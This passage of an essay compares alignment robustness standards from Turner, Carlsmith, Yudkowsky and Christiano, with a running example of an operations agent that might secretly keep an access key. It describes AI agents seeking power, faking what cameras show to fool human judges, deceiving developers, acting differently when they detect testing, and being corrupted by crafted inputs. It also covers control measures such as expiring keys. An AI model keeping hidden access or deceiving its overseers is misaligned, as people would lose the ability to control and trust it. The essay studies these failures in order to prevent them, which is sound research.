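This is a good reply to the idea that any flaw in an agent's motives must eventually cause a disaster, but it assumes the agent already has good motives and can see the danger coming. Critics pointed out that an agent that values diamonds and worthless imitations equally won't think producing imitations is a mistake. Likewise, if the operations agent learned to value "someone trustworthy can always get in" and counted itself as trustworthy, it would see no reason not to keep a key.

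Turner's argument also covers only inputs that the agent would have to seek out, but an outsider can send it a corrupting support ticket that it did not seek. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes all machine learning systems of the time as vulnerable to such attacks.

Researchers also disagree about whether powerful agents would search for inputs that exploit weaknesses in their own values. In the discussion under *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?*, one participant can't think of a powerful design based on reinforcement learning that wouldn't. Another replies that the part of an agent that makes plans isn't a separate agent with its own aims.

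### Carlsmith on motives that are good enough

Carlsmith's narrower standard requires an agent to be safe on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He defends it against an argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares. They argue that training gives AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, that the world these AIs would most like would be worthless to people, and that a superintelligent AI could create that world.

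Carlsmith accepts that an AI's drives may well be strange, and that a slightly wrong goal could ruin the world if something very powerful pursued it without limit. But he wants to build an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to take power, rather than one that people would trust to run the future. He thinks this aim leaves much more room for error.

He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. This AI might still be honest in every situation that matters, just as two people can both be honest at work even if they disagree about whether some far-fetched statement counts as a lie.

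A mistaken concept does less damage when an agent uses it to rule out actions than when the agent tries to maximize how well something fits it. A program with a slightly wrong concept of a cat may still recognize nearly every photograph of a cat, but the possible image it rates as most catlike may look nothing like one. Carlsmith hopes that an agent can use "don't take power" in the first way, to rule out plans.

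Even when strange motives lead to strange behavior, the agent may not seek power. Suppose the operations agent departs from its instructions on 5 percent of dangerous inputs, and 2 percent of those departures involve keeping access. It would then seek power on one dangerous input in 1,000, or about once a year. Carlsmith thinks that if an occasional copy of an AI goes wrong on an odd input, people could use the many copies that still work to help deal with it. That seems reasonable if the failures are independent, but much less so if all the copies receive the same trigger on the same day.

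Carlsmith takes several difficulties seriously. An agent may find ways around a rule or build a second agent that doesn't follow it. Its concepts may also change as it learns, so that a rule no longer covers what its designers had in mind. He says that relying on superintelligent AIs with poorly understood drives would be extremely scary and that people should try very hard to avoid it. But he claims that nobody has shown that small flaws in an agent's willingness to accept correction usually lead to catastrophe.

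### Yudkowsky on security mindset

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, explains why very rare failures can still matter. A program that reads 1,000 bytes has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one in an afternoon.

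Yudkowsky stresses that the danger comes from the search, whoever or whatever is doing it. A planning process that searches hard for results could reach states its designers never imagined, even if nobody intended an attack.

He distinguishes ordinary paranoia, which means blocking every attack you can think of, from security mindset, which means relying on fewer assumptions. Someone who is paranoid about a password file hides it, or encrypts it and hides the key. Using seven hidden keys would add much less safety than it seems to, because a thief who can read two can probably read them all. A better engineer stores only a one-way hash of each password, which the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the password, so a thief who reads the file still can't use it to log in.

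The company could apply this to the operations agent by making every key expire after an hour and having a separate machine issue new ones. A key the agent secretly kept would soon be useless, so the company would no longer have to assume that the agent never keeps one. The company would still have to protect the machine that issues the keys and limit what the agent could do in an hour.

Yudkowsky also argues that nobody should run an AI that is searching for ways to hurt people, even if barriers make the search likely to fail. He prefers a list of methods that people have approved to a list of forbidden ones, because an approved list rules out unexpected methods by default. But useful new methods then have to wait for approval.

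Arbital's *AI safety mindset* explains why this kind of work is harder than building a bridge, which takes only one design that stands up. A security engineer's design must withstand every available attack, and years without a successful attack don't prove that none exists. Adding parts can also make a design less secure. The designers of the German Enigma machine added a wheel that sent each letter back through the others, which helped codebreakers because it meant no letter could ever be encrypted as itself.

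Arbital treats even exotic failures as major bugs because they may show that the whole method is wrong. It also concedes that the comparison with security is imperfect, since an AI shouldn't be an adversary if everything goes right.

### One critical try

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky thinks people could probably align a very powerful AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the first attempt on which failure would kill everyone, when people will still be using immature methods. *Do we have a plan for the "first critical try" problem?* describes this concern as hard to answer because software rarely works the first time.

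Engineers can prepare for a critical attempt by practicing on safer ones. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects this to help less than people hope, because an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ in important ways from weaker ones. In a comment quoted under *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that people have to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn what they need beforehand. Another commenter replies that the complaint doesn't fit Yudkowsky's more recent account. Carlsmith also separates the two claims in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. The first can be true without the second, since a surgeon gets only one chance with each patient but has usually learned a lot from earlier ones.

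Carlsmith has his own version of the problem, which he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test an agent on safe inputs and then rely on it to behave well on dangerous ones, where a failure could be final. He doesn't think this is always hard. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed people on the Moon without being able to rehearse the whole thing. But five further problems make it harder with AI:

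- Developers may not be able to tell whether the agent's behavior was good.
- They may see that it was bad and still not know how to fix it.
- They can't produce some inputs, such as a technology that nobody has invented.
- The agent may deliberately mislead them.
- They don't understand how it works inside.

The third problem gets worse as agents improve. Developers can safely let a weak agent practice on a connected server, but not one that can hack its way out, so they have fewer safe tests for the agents they most need to test.

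There may also be many critical tries, since each more capable agent or more powerful job can add one. If each try has a 99 percent chance of going well and the risks are independent, the chance that 50 tries all go well is only about 61 percent. Raising that to 99 percent would require a risk of about one in 5,000 on each try. But success on the first try would be useful evidence about the rest, and a safe agent could help people prepare for the next one.

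### Testing each case against the other

Yudkowsky's best example, the rare input that someone finds by searching, is a serious problem for Turner. Turner's agent avoids looking for such inputs but can't stop an outsider from sending one. Carlsmith's standard covers this case, but it becomes almost as strict as "never, on any input" if attackers can send nearly anything. A weaker standard mainly lets the developer ignore inputs that nobody can or would send, such as an asteroid strike.

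The agent's own search for good plans is a problem for both Turner and Carlsmith. Suppose one in every 10,000 plans the agent considers seeks power in a way that its rule against taking power fails to recognize. If it considers a single plan, the risk is 0.01 percent. If it considers 10,000 and picks the most effective, and extra access makes plans more effective, the risk is about 63 percent. Turner could reply that a well-motivated agent wouldn't look for gaps in its own rule, but a search for the most effective plan will tend to find them anyway. The reply works only if the agent also dislikes power-seeking that its rule misses. Carlsmith's case is therefore strongest for agents that do limited jobs with limited access, and weaker for agents that push hard toward a distant goal.

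Carlsmith's best examples are a problem for Yudkowsky's position. Some input, such as an elaborate deception, could probably turn almost any friend against us, but it would be silly to trust nobody for that reason. A rare failure doesn't by itself show that a system, such as an image classifier, is unfit for use. Current language models also behave reasonably well in many situations unlike those in their training, and Carlsmith argues that people who count the bad surprises as evidence should count the good ones too.

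These examples are less reassuring than they seem, because the grounds for confidence in them may not carry over to AI agents. We know a lot about friends because we are human and have known many people. The engineers behind the Moon landing had well-tested physics and didn't have to worry that the system they were studying would deceive them. Developers do have some advantages that we lack with friends, since they can run an AI through millions of safe situations and change one detail at a time. But those tests tell them much less if the agent recognizes that it is being tested.

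Carlsmith seems right about what has to be true for an agent to be safe, because inputs the agent never receives do no harm. Yudkowsky is more persuasive about what developers should rely on, because they can't predict exactly which inputs it will receive. A company could accept Carlsmith's standard for the operations agent and still use expiring keys, so it has fewer inputs to predict.

### The worst case as a way of doing research

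Christiano takes a third position in *My research methodology*. He uses the worst case to choose which training methods to work on, without making it a condition for releasing an AI. He alternates between proposing a method and looking for a plausible story of how it could fail.

One simple method is to train an AI to choose plans that look good to people on predicted video. In Christiano's story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the people judging it, then finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake what the cameras show. The fake looks better than any real outcome. He doesn't know whether this would happen, but he can't rule it out, so he keeps looking for a better method.

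The stories must also be plausible. Christiano dropped one in which an AI simulates the world atom by atom, including the computer it runs on, because no computer could do this. He kept the objection, though, because the same difficulty arose in a more realistic story, in which the AI thinks in terms that people don't share.

Working to a worst-case standard has practical advantages. Thinking of one way for a method to fail is often quicker than finding out how it usually behaves. Researchers can use simple, extreme cases, and a method that survives them is more likely to work on future AIs that nobody can yet describe. In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method that seems to work. A failed search might still identify a simple case in which misalignment looks unavoidable.

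He also rejects a method if it would make an AI uncompetitive. He says it matters a great deal whether an aligned AI costs 1.01 times as much as an unaligned one or 101 times as much, and that researchers will have to measure this. He doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best, he thinks, there will be convincing arguments and some years in which people try and fail to find a plausible story of how the method fails, followed by far more practical work than theory.

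In the comments, a reader ranks possible standards from naive alignment, where a developer accepts a story about why a method works, up to security mindset, which requires a detailed argument that the method can't fail. Christiano's approach is in the middle. He regards security mindset as a later stopping point on the same path, and expects experiments to increasingly replace this kind of theory as researchers approach that point.

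Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's description of severe misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. He argued that it happens by default when an AI optimizes for almost anything, and that nobody can yet write down a method that avoids it. Christiano changed the wording. He compared the problem to a malicious file that makes a computer record everything its owner types. This can easily happen with careless software, but good software should be able to prevent it in every case.

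Christiano also said that he disagrees with Yudkowsky about the odds of success mostly because he thinks it much more likely that people will get by with improvised methods until early AI systems change the situation completely, rather than because they disagree about theory. This suggests he doesn't think an AI must pass his worst-case test before anyone deploys it.
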